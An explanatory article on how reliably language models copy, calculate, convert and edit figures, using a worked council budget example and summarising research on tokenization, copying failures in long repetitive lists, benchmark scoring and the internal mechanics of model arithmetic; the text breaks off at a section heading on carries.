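# How reliable language models are with numbers, and when to trust their numerical edits

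## What language models do with numbers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are examples. People use them to draft, summarise, check and copyedit reports, accounts and news stories, and much of that text is full of figures. A wrong digit can do more harm than a clumsy phrase because it can make the text false, and it looks as plausible on the page as the right digit.

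### A council budget

Suppose a council publishes its budget for the coming year. Total spending rises from £48.6m to £52.3m. The largest of four departments receives £21.4m, up from £18.9m the year before, and the other three receive £14.9m, £9.2m and £6.8m. A reporter, or a model working for one, writes that the budget is up £3.7m, or 7.6%, and that the largest department's share has risen from 38.9% to 40.9%.

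Some of these are extracted figures, which the writer only has to copy from the council's document. The rest are derived, which means the writer has to work them out.

| Figure | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| £48.6m and £52.3m | extracted | the totals for last year and this year |
| £21.4m, £14.9m, £9.2m, £6.8m | extracted | this year's four allocations |
| £18.9m | extracted | the largest department's allocation last year |
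| £3.7m | derived | 52.3 − 48.6 |
| 7.6% | derived | 3.7 ÷ 48.6 = 0.0761 |
| 38.9% | derived | 18.9 ÷ 48.6 = 0.3889 |
| 40.9% | derived | 21.4 ÷ 52.3 = 0.4092 |

Whether a figure is extracted or derived depends on how the writer got it. If the council had published only the four allocations and the model had added them up, the same £52.3m would be derived. If the council's press release had contained the 7.6%, that percentage would be extracted. An editor who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which kind of figure it contains.

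### Tokens and context

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude. The tokenizer usually splits a long number into several tokens, and where it splits the number depends on the model.

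Language models commonly split numbers into either groups of three digits or single digits. According to Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining one or two digits at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to use a similar scheme, while Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 treat every digit as a separate token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese Qwen models use single digits and newer versions of Meta's Llama use groups of three. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, inferred from Anthropic's token counter that Claude models in use in September 2026 still grouped digits in threes.

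Punctuation interrupts a run of digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which a three-digit tokenizer turns into 271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. By the same rule the number in £48.6m becomes "48", a point and "6". In a one-digit model it becomes "4", "8", a point and "6". Write the sum out as 48600000 and the three-digit pieces are 486, 000 and 00. Put the commas in, as 48,600,000, and they are 48, 600 and 000 with commas between. The amount is the same each time. But nothing in the piece "486" marks it as the start of forty-eight million; that depends on how many digits follow. (The split also affects how well a model adds.)

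A language model stores a separate list of values for each token. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examines several model families in which every whole number from 0 to 999 has its own token. In those models, 486 and 487 are separate tokens, much as "council" and "budget" are, and any connection between them has to come from training.

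The context is all the text the model can use when it answers: the instructions, any documents the user has pasted in, the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written. Anthropic compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the context of these models holds a million tokens by default, enough for most budget papers with all their appendices.

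A figure in an answer can therefore come from the context or from what the model retained in training, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls parametric memory. If the council's document is in the context, the model can copy £48.6m from it. Otherwise, the model may still produce a figure of the sort that usually follows the words "last year's budget of", and the sentence will read just as well. The two sources are harder to tell apart in long conversations. When the context is nearly full, the application has the model summarise the conversation and replaces the original with the summary, which may omit details. Any figure the model quotes after that may be copied from the summary rather than from the original document.

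### Writing from left to right

To write, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation. The model cannot change a token it has already written, though it can write a correction later.

Models write from left to right, which suits prose better than long addition. As Bie and colleagues point out, long addition runs from right to left. For the four departments, the tenths (4, 9, 2 and 8) add up to 23, which gives a 3 and a carry of 2. The units add up to 20, and the carried 2 makes 22, which gives a 2 and another carry of 2. The tens add up to 3, and the carried 2 makes 5. The total is 52.3, and the 5 is worked out last. A model that goes straight to the answer has to write the 5 first, before it has written out either carry.

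Token size affects how many digits of an answer a model must settle at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example of 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 writes 578 as a single token, so it must settle all three digits in one step. Qwen 2 writes one digit per token, so it must settle the 5 first but can leave the 7 and the 8 until it reaches them, when the earlier digits are already in its context.

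### Step-by-step reasoning and tool calls

A model can get around the problem with step-by-step reasoning, which means writing out its working before its final answer. Once "tenths make 23, carry 2" is in the context, the model can use that carry instead of having to produce it and the answer in the same step.

Many current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which take up space in the context but are not returned to the user's program. A setting controls the amount of effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set it to none. Reasoning is also always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies' models adjust how much they reason to the task, so an answer of "7.6%" may follow a full calculation or almost no working. The model also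 writes the working one token at a time, so it can contain wrong digits just as any other text from the model can.

In a tool call, the model passes a calculation to another program, such as a calculator or a code interpreter. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The model writes a structured request, for instance to evaluate (52.3 − 48.6) ÷ 48.6. Other software runs it and adds the result, 0.0761, to the model's context, and the model continues writing. Ordinary software does the division itself, so that step is very reliable.

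The model still decides whether to call the calculator, enters the numbers and copies the result. If it enters 46.8 instead of 48.6, the calculator returns 11.8%, and nothing about that answer looks wrong. Developers also cannot always force the model to use the calculator. With Claude Fable 5.2, they can allow or forbid tool calls, but they can only ask for one in the instructions. Anthropic also lists summarisation among the tasks that do not need a tool. That seems fair for the words, but a model summarising a budget might calculate a percentage that nobody requested.

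### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The software that picks each token draws it at random according to the model's probabilities, a process called sampling, so it sometimes picks a less probable token. A setting called temperature controls how often this happens. If, hypothetically, the right token for a percentage has a 98% probability of being picked, on average one draft in fifty will contain something else, even with the same prompt and source.

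Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but this does not quite eliminate the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits in each intermediate result, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load, and the order of the additions can change with the batch size. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference may swap them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a swap early in an answer can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

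Users can't change the temperature on some of the newest models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page requires it to be 1.0 or left unset, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting for Fable 5.2. For an editor, one clean draft is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean.

### Five operations, and what counts as an error in each

"Handling numbers" covers several different jobs, and a model may do one of them well and another badly.

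Copying means reproducing an extracted figure. Changing £48.6m to £46.8m is an error, and so is dropping the "m". Errors are harder to spot when every character is right but the figure now refers to the wrong thing, such as when £48.6m is given as this year's budget but the source gives it for something else.

Calculating derives a figure from inputs. The result is wrong if it does not follow from those inputs at the precision given, or if the inputs themselves are wrong. For example, dividing the £3.7m rise by this year's total gives 7.1%, but this is not the growth rate, because growth is measured against last year's total.

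Converting a figure changes its form but should not change the amount, as when £48.6m becomes £48,600,000 or pounds become euros at a stated rate. Converted figures count as derived. Converting £48.6m to £4.86m would be an error because the amount has changed. A conversion can also suggest more precision than the source supports. A reader may take £48,600,000 as exact to the pound when the council had rounded to the nearest £100,000.

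A numerical claim is a statement whose truth depends on a quantity, a date or a comparison. To check one, a model compares it with evidence and judges whether it is correct. If the correct figure is 7.6%, the model can wrongly accept "up 8.6%" or wrongly reject "up 7.6%". An editor who acts on the wrong rejection introduces an error into a correct text.

Editing changes the wording around figures. Unless the instruction asks for a new number, every figure should keep its value, unit and meaning. It is an error to change a digit, drop a figure, or turn "up 7.6%" into "up nearly 8%" when nobody asked for rounding. Editing is awkward because it can involve the other operations too. A model that regenerates a page has to copy every figure on it, may convert some to fit a house style, and may "correct" a total, so errors can appear far from the sentence that needed work.

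### Exact match, and why nearly right is wrong

The plainest way to score an answer is exact match, which counts it as right only if it equals the correct one in full. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formal version. For N questions, with yᵢ the correct answer to question i and ŷᵢ the model's answer,

Exact match = (1/N) × Σ 1(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

where the term after the Σ is 1 if the two are identical, character for character, and 0 if they are not. There is no partial credit. If the answer is £52.3m, then £52.4m scores the same as £5.23m.

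Applied literally, the rule is too strict about format, because it rejects 1,234 where the reference has 1234. Researchers usually standardise the format of answers first, but this can still misjudge them. Bie and colleagues remove commas, so 1,234 passes, but 1 234 with a space fails. Their rule also accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999", even though the answer given is 9999. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), a dataset for testing how models read charts, treats "1K" and "1,000" as the same answer.

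Some tests accept answers that are close but not exact. *ChartQAPro* (2025), another chart test, allows a 5% error in numbers but requires years to be exact. Years need this exception because, as *EvoChart* (2024) shows, a 5% margin would accept 2008 when the answer is 1995. *ChartGalaxy++* still allows 5% on some questions, and 0.1% on others. A margin is reasonable when the model has to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar. *EvoChart* allows 5% for such estimates but requires an exact match where the chart prints the value. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, sets a separate margin for each question and requires an exact match for small counts and for quantities that are exact by nature.

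The council's largest department has a 40.9% share, so the 5% margin allows an error of just over 2 percentage points. Last year's share, 38.9%, falls within that margin. A model that reported last year's share as this year's would be marked correct, but the change the story is about would be lost. Smaller errors also do harm, because readers can add up the figures. Writing £14.8m instead of £14.9m is an error of less than 1%, but the four departments' figures would no longer total £52.3m.

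A published figure needs to match exactly in amount (at the precision printed), in unit and in what it refers to, but its format can differ. "About £52m" is fine if the writer meant to round.

### Why advanced mathematics does not settle the question

AI systems have won medals at international mathematics competitions and proved new results, but this may not mean that they can manage a council budget. In people, arithmetic is part of the foundation for higher mathematics, as Bie and colleagues observe. Someone's skill at higher mathematics is therefore good evidence that they can do arithmetic, but a language model did not learn the two in that order.

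The tasks also differ in how the work is checked. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through a proof step by step, and researchers can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works, whereas a paragraph in a news story often gets a single attempt and a quick read. Much of what can go wrong in that paragraph also isn't mathematical. Someone has to look at the council's document to establish whether last year's budget was £48.6m or £46.8m, because reasoning alone can't settle it.

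## How models copy numbers, and when the copy is wrong

A language model copies a figure by writing it token by token, like any other text, so one wrong token makes the copy wrong. Copying can therefore fail even though it looks like the easiest of the five operations because the figure is already in the context.

### Copying by position and by context

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier tokens. Before the model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the tokens with the most weight have the most influence on what it writes. To copy correctly, the model has to put most of the weight on the right token in the source. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it could do this.

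One way to copy is by position, where the model finds the k-th item of the source to write the k-th item of the copy. This is correct for any text, but the distance between an item and its copy depends on the length of the source. If the copy comes straight after the list, each original is 12 places back for a list of 12 figures and 500 places back for a list of 500. Most models encode how far apart two tokens are, so to copy by position they first have to compute the length of the list.

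The other way is to copy by context. The model finds where the last few tokens it wrote occurred earlier, and writes whatever came next there. Researchers call the part of the model that does this an induction head. It needs two layers, or stages of processing. In the first, each token picks up information about the token before it. In the second, the model finds an earlier token whose predecessor matches the token it has just written. Suppose the council's document contains "spending last year was £48.6m" and the model has written "last year was £". If those words occur only once in the document, the model finds them and writes the token that follows, "48".

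A model can copy by context at any distance without counting, but the last few tokens must be distinctive, and in a column of figures they may not be.

### Losing the place in a column

Suppose an appendix to the budget lists twelve monthly payments to a contractor, in pounds, with no month names beside them.

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
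| Payment | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,275 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,275 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,325 |

A model has copied the first five figures in a column and should now write 1,300. The last two figures it wrote were 1,250 and 1,250. That pair occurs four times in the column, followed by 1,275, 1,300, 1,275 and 1,325. Matching the last three figures narrows the choice to two places, lines 3–5 and lines 9–11. Matching all five still leaves two, lines 1–5 and lines 7–11. Only the heading above line 1 distinguishes them.

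If the model continues from the later place, it writes 1,325 and stops, because the source has nothing after that. The copy then has six payments instead of twelve and adds up to £7,600 instead of £15,175. The model could also make the opposite mistake after line 11, writing the 1,300 from line 6 and repeating the lines that follow it. Either way, every figure in the copy is a real payment, so an editor who looks each one up in the appendix will find it.

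A current model would probably copy twelve figures correctly. The published failures involve much longer lists.

### Tests on long and repetitive lists

In June 2026 Wen and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. In one task, which resembles ordinary office work, each model received a comma-separated list of 200, 300, 400 or 500 measurements and had to copy it into a Python list. The researchers generated the values, to two decimal places, from nine kinds of simulated signal, such as a pendulum or a sawtooth scan. Every signal repeated after 2 to 10 values, so a list of 500 contained the same block at least 50 times. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right and in order.

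The other task, binary copy, used strings made from two different symbols and between 128 and 4,095 symbols long. In one version, about 95% of the symbols were the same letter. In the other, the researchers started with a short string and repeatedly replaced it with two copies of itself separated by a random symbol, until it was long enough.

All five models failed on a substantial share of these inputs, though every input fit easily in the context window. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

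The researchers suspected that models copy by context and chose these repetitive strings to expose it, so the scores are a poor guide to how models handle a typical table. They also don't show how many figures were wrong. A model that copied half of its 500-item lists perfectly would have got only about one figure in 720 wrong if its errors were independent. In practice they are not, since a model that loses its place may get everything after that point wrong. The researchers also switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, so the scores describe fairly quick answers.

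Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition while keeping the length constant. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed each symbol with probability p. A block of m symbols stays intact with probability (1 − p)^m, so 92% of blocks stay intact when m is 4 and p is 2%, and 35% when m is 10 and p is 10%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact. Because the length never changed, this is better evidence for copying by context than the fall in accuracy on longer lists is.

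Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but often failed when the string contained long runs of one letter or consisted of a single letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. It stopped too early on a string of i's and returned nothing for another single-letter string. Qwen3.5 gave 112 empty answers across the experiment, none of them to a random string.

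The only hard part of copying a string of one repeated letter is stopping at the right length. The next letter is always the same, and the last few tokens are identical after 200 b's and after 300. Tokenization makes the letters harder to count. An OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of "bbbb", so the model has to stop after the 75th. A long column of zeros in a set of accounts would pose much the same problem.

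Researchers had already seen this weakness in small transformers trained from scratch. *Born a Transformer* (2025) describes such results and says it is unclear whether they are relevant to large commercial models. They now seem to be relevant, at least for repeated text.

### Why models do not simply count

Wen and colleagues prove two theorems about what a transformer can do. The first is that no single-layer transformer can correctly copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five symbols long if its information about position depends only on the distances between tokens. A single layer can copy from a fixed distance back, but the distance it needs changes with the length of the string.

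The second theorem shows that two layers are enough to copy by position, even with RoPE (rotary position embedding), the position encoding most current models use. The first layer can compute where each token stands relative to markers around the source, and the second can use this to find the matching token. The length limit grows with the size of the model's internal values. Large models have far more than two layers, so they should be able to copy this way, but something in training leads them to rely on context as well.

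The researchers trained a small model on strings of up to 100 symbols and examined its attention on a string that it copied wrongly. Some of the attention went to the markers around the source, as copying by position would require, and some followed matching local contexts. In the last layer, attention fell on the correct token and also, at regular intervals, on wrong tokens nearby. The model was mixing the two methods. Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models do the same. That would explain why both length and repetition make them copy less accurately, but nobody has yet traced this inside GPT-5.5.

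Rounding may contribute too. If a program repeatedly adds the same small amount to a total, rounding eventually stops the total from changing. Guo and colleagues show that this can happen in attention over a long run of identical tokens. Past a certain point in a run of b's, one more b doesn't change the model's prediction. If that prediction is "another b", the model never stops. Their proof covers some ways of encoding position but not RoPE, though small RoPE models they trained had the same trouble. Near the maximum training length of 2,000 letters, these models correctly copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of strings of one repeated letter, and the second figure varied widely between training runs.

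Both teams propose changing how the model encodes position. Wen and colleagues give each token a row number and a column number, like a cell in a spreadsheet. The row number goes up at every line break, and the column number resets to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, matching items are always one row apart and either in the same column or a fixed number of columns apart, however long the list is.

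They tested this by training models with up to 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable internal values) to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. On strings of about 2,000 symbols, the largest standard model got 26.8% right and the two-dimensional one got them all right. At about 4,000, the scores were 0% and 92%. The two models did about equally well on common-sense questions. The method depends on line breaks, though a more complicated version learns where rows begin. Developers have to build the method in during training, so users can't switch it on in an existing model.

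Guo and colleagues' small model encodes each token's distance from a marker as the remainders after dividing by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The 137th token has remainders 2, 4, 5 and 7, a combination that next occurs at the 5,142nd token because the pattern repeats every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 tokens. After training on strings of at most 2,000 letters, the model copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly. Just beyond 5,005, its accuracy on random strings collapsed, which is good evidence that it was copying by position.

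### Copying passages from real documents

Periodic signals and rows of b's are rare in an editor's work. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on three more realistic copying tasks and one artificial one. In the first, the model finds contract clauses by their headings in a US company filing and returns them in JSON, a structured data format. In the second, it returns a passage from a scientific paper, given the opening words and the kind of detail the passage should contain. In the third, it explains a block of computer code and then quotes it. In the artificial task, it copies out a long random key, like those computers use to log in to one another.

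The researchers required an exact match, except that they ignored blank lines, spaces at either end and, for code, some differences in spacing. They tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, with and without a copying aid called CopyGen. They also tested some commercial models, of which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best.

| Text to copy | Three small models | Same models with CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
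|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7% | 23.6% | 56.0% |
| Passages from papers | 62.3% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 82.5% |

The models mainly made two types of error: they got a token wrong inside the passage, or they stopped copying too late or too soon. When copying a key, one model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but got the characters around it right. When asked for a laboratory procedure, one model treated the full stop after the first sentence as the end of the passage and left out the sentence about the control cells.

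Zhang and colleagues explain both types with a quantity they call the source margin. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. The margin is

Δ = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token

At a margin of Δ, the source token is e^Δ times as probable as its strongest rival. It is about 20 times as probable at a margin of 3 and equally probable at 0. When the margin is negative, the rival is more probable.

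In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large margins, while the margins for errors clustered near zero. When the model wrote a wrong character, the right one was usually just behind its rival. When the model copied past the end of the passage, the next token in the source was still just ahead. Because most margins are large, random sampling adds few errors. Qwen3-8B copied about 76% of the passages from papers correctly at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 77% at zero.

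CopyGen is a form of copy-constrained decoding, which steers the choice of tokens as the model writes, without changing the model. It first checks whether at least the last five tokens match a stretch of the source. If they do, a small additional network judges whether the model should be copying, and another estimates how much more to copy. CopyGen then raises or lowers the margin of each proposed token in order and keeps everything before the first token whose adjusted margin is zero or less. For example, a correct character with a margin of −0.2 is kept if the adjustment is +0.5, because its adjusted margin is 0.3.

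The adjustment has to depend on the situation. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three document tasks from 58.0% to 59.5%, while learned adjustments raised it to 72.9%. A slip in mid-passage and the true end of a passage can have similar margins, so a fixed bonus that corrects an error in one place makes the model keep copying past the end in another. CopyGen also needs access to the model's internal values, which an editor using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

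### Choosing the passage or altering it

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of the 250 random keys without a mistake, but only 79 of the 141 contract answers. Trouble reproducing characters probably doesn't explain the gap, since it should have affected the keys most, where nothing helps a model guess the next character. The key task only requires the model to copy the whole text, while the contract task also requires it to find the right clauses, decide where each begins and ends, keep the headings and fit the result into JSON.

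The scoring of long extracts is also strict, and sometimes odd. The printed contract example has a stray document stamp, 201380721_5, in the middle of a sentence, and the reference answer keeps it. A model that sensibly left the stamp out would fail on all four clauses. In the printed example from a paper, the expected answer omits a bracketed reference number that appears in the source sentence, so an exact copy of the printed sentence would count as wrong.

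Results from the small models support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B (gave it further training) on 658 contract examples, which raised its score on contracts from 5.7% to 90.1%. Fine-tuning on 2,250 keys raised its score on keys only from 53.6% to 56.0%. The contract examples seem more likely to have taught the model the format and boundaries of a clause than how to copy. The wording of the instruction also affected scores, with Qwen3-8B falling from 77.2% to 55.9% on the same passages when the researchers rephrased the instruction for the papers task.

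In another test, the small models could only produce continuations that occur in the source. This should prevent most altered characters, but the average stayed at 54.5% on keys and hardly changed on papers, though it improved on code. Many of the failures on keys and papers therefore probably came from stopping at the wrong point.

Still, small models do alter characters, and they got nearly half of the keys wrong when there was no passage to choose. DeepSeek could still alter the wording of contracts despite its near-perfect score on keys. A model strongly predicts how a legal sentence will continue, so it could replace unusual wording with a more likely phrase, which isn't a risk with a random key. For a strong model, most of the shortfall on contracts probably comes from choosing, delimiting and formatting the passage, though exact match cannot separate these errors from altered wording.

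Models can also pick the wrong text to copy while reasoning. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven models arithmetic problems whose figures were scattered through thousands of tokens of irrelevant description. All seven copied long passages of the prompt into their reasoning, and copied more as the prompt got longer. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt rose from 20% to 30% as the prompt grew from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. In Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 42% to 71%.

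With the longest prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55–64% of problems right when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied in long stretches. As the copied share rose above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. The correct answers had drawn more on the relevant passages and less on the filler. This is a correlation, and a model may copy a lot because its reasoning has already gone wrong. But differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the pattern, since it held among problems with the same number of steps.

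### A short figure, a long identifier and a large table

None of these experiments tested a single short figure, but the keys allow a rough estimate. The printed sample key has more than 600 characters. If the others are as long, two failures in 250 keys amount to about one error in 75,000 characters. A strong model should therefore very rarely turn £48.6m into £46.8m when copying. It is more likely to copy the wrong figure, particularly from a sentence such as "£21.4m, up from £18.9m", where two amounts of the same kind appear together. An editor with one minute to check a copied figure should spend most of it checking that the figure matches the year, department and unit.

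A long identifier, such as an account number or a grant reference, has no meaning that would help a reader notice a mistake. If it looks random, context matching suits it well and a strong model will nearly always copy it correctly. By the same rough calculation, a small model makes about one slip in 1,000 characters, which would spoil about 2% of 22-character bank account numbers. Runs of the same digit need extra attention because it is easy to miss that 7000000041 has become 700000041, and a missing zero makes the reference useless. A program can instantly compare the copy with the original, and any difference is a reason to reject the copy.

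In a large table, the main danger is that rows go missing, repeat or change places, so the check has to cover the number of rows, their order and the totals. Checking only that each figure occurs somewhere in the source would pass the six-payment version of the contractor's column. Row labels should help, because "September 1,300" is a more distinctive context than "1,300", although neither Wen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested this. Copying a long table in shorter blocks should also help, since accuracy fell with length. It is safer still not to have the model retype the table, especially if the document will be edited several times, because each new copy could lose a row.

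## How models add and multiply without a calculator

A model has to calculate derived figures, such as the council's £3.7m rise and 7.6% growth rate, rather than copy them. It can do this in a single step when the numbers are small. Larger numbers take many steps, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to make the result wrong.

### Numbers as positions on a dial

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (6 to 8 billion parameters), add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. All three have a single token for each of these numbers and for each sum, so they write the whole answer at once. Of the 10,000 possible additions, Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

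Inside the models, the values that represent a number change in a regular way as the number goes up. Part of the pattern rises steadily, and the rest repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The part with period 10 works like a dial with ten positions, on which 7, 17 and 47 all point the same way because they have the same last digit. Combining a circle like this with the steady rise, which is a straight line, makes a helix.

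Adding on a dial means rotating. To add 47 and 38 on the dial of ten, where each unit is 36°, start with their positions, 252° and 288°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°, the position for numbers that end in 5. On the dial of 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the positions are 169.2° and 136.8°. These add up to 306°, the position for 85. The number 185 has the same position as 85 on every dial, but the straight part of the helix separates the two.

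In GPT-J, attention in the early and middle layers brings both helices to the last token. Groups of simple units called neurons combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into scores for the possible answers. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a different addition problem and replaced its internal values for one number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's own values for that number. Deleting the helix harmed addition about as much as deleting all of the model's internal values for that number.

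The researchers could not find exactly how the neurons combine the two helices. The helix described the models less well when they had to multiply by 1.5 or to divide and drop the remainder.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier described the same kind of calculation differently. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations, again with numbers short enough to be single tokens. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it, rather than with a single procedure.

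The main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose other neurons favour results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and another neuron that favours a narrower range would put 158 ahead. The model gets the right answer although no single neuron does the subtraction.

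About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, and 91% of them matched a rule that the researchers could describe. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the correct answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero.

This also suggests how a model gets a small sum wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to have fewer relevant rules for the sums it got wrong. It had more, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore have only slightly more support than the correct one, as in many copying errors.

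### How far the two accounts agree

Both studies tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their 8-billion-parameter Llama models are closely related. Both teams found that attention brings the numbers to the last position, where neurons in the middle and later layers do the arithmetic. Many of the rules also fit the dials, since a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a pattern with a period of 2, and one that responds to a last digit of 8 follows a pattern with a period of 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the most important neurons in GPT-J with a description based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

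Researchers disagree about whether these neurons make up one method. Nikankin and colleagues think repeating patterns are only part of a larger, less tidy collection of rules. They found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the neurons carry out a recognisable algorithm for addition, but accept that it may be one of several, and it explained Llama less well than the other two models. The dials probably describe small additions well, while the rules cover more kinds of arithmetic in less detail.

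Both studies are about older models answering in one step. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model that reads one digit at a time needs another method to combine the digits. So does any model adding numbers too long for one token. These models may still use the dials for part of the calculation, but neither study tested this.

### Why four-digit multiplication is hard to learn

In long addition, each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplication is less convenient. In 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, the thousands column is

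4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 = 60

and the columns to its right add a carry of 6, which makes 66. The thousands digit of the answer is therefore 6, with another 6 to carry. All eight digits of the two numbers went into it. (These links between distant digits are also why *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses multiplication as a test.)

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) studies small models trained to multiply two four-digit numbers without showing their working. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of the products right. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. These models reached a point where no small step helped, even though they still lacked most of the method.

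Another training method succeeded by starting with examples that show every step, then gradually removing the steps until the model had to give the answer directly. A model trained this way got 100% right. The researchers could read the running sums from its internal values, but not from those of the models that failed. The successful model's early layers multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products, and its later layers retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer.

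The researchers then trained the failed two-layer model to predict the running sum at each step as well, and its accuracy rose to 99%. Two layers had been enough, but ordinary training had not led the model to keep the running sums.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the links between distant digits exist only because the digits are written in a single line. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. The two explanations are compatible, since a better layout and a better training target both make the intermediate results easier to find. A person using a finished model can't change either one and can only ask the model to write out its working.

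The working has to be in small enough steps. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) follows a model with about 10.6 million parameters as it multiplies 983 by 43. The method splits this into six products:

36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 42,269

The model multiplied single digits correctly and attached the right number of zeros, but failed when it had to add all the products at once. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, so writing a subtotal after each addition (38,700, then 41,900, and so on) would probably have helped. Large models can manage bigger steps, but a total that immediately follows a long row of numbers is still worth checking.

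*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without any written reasoning, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but that even the leading models can't do five-digit ones.

### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

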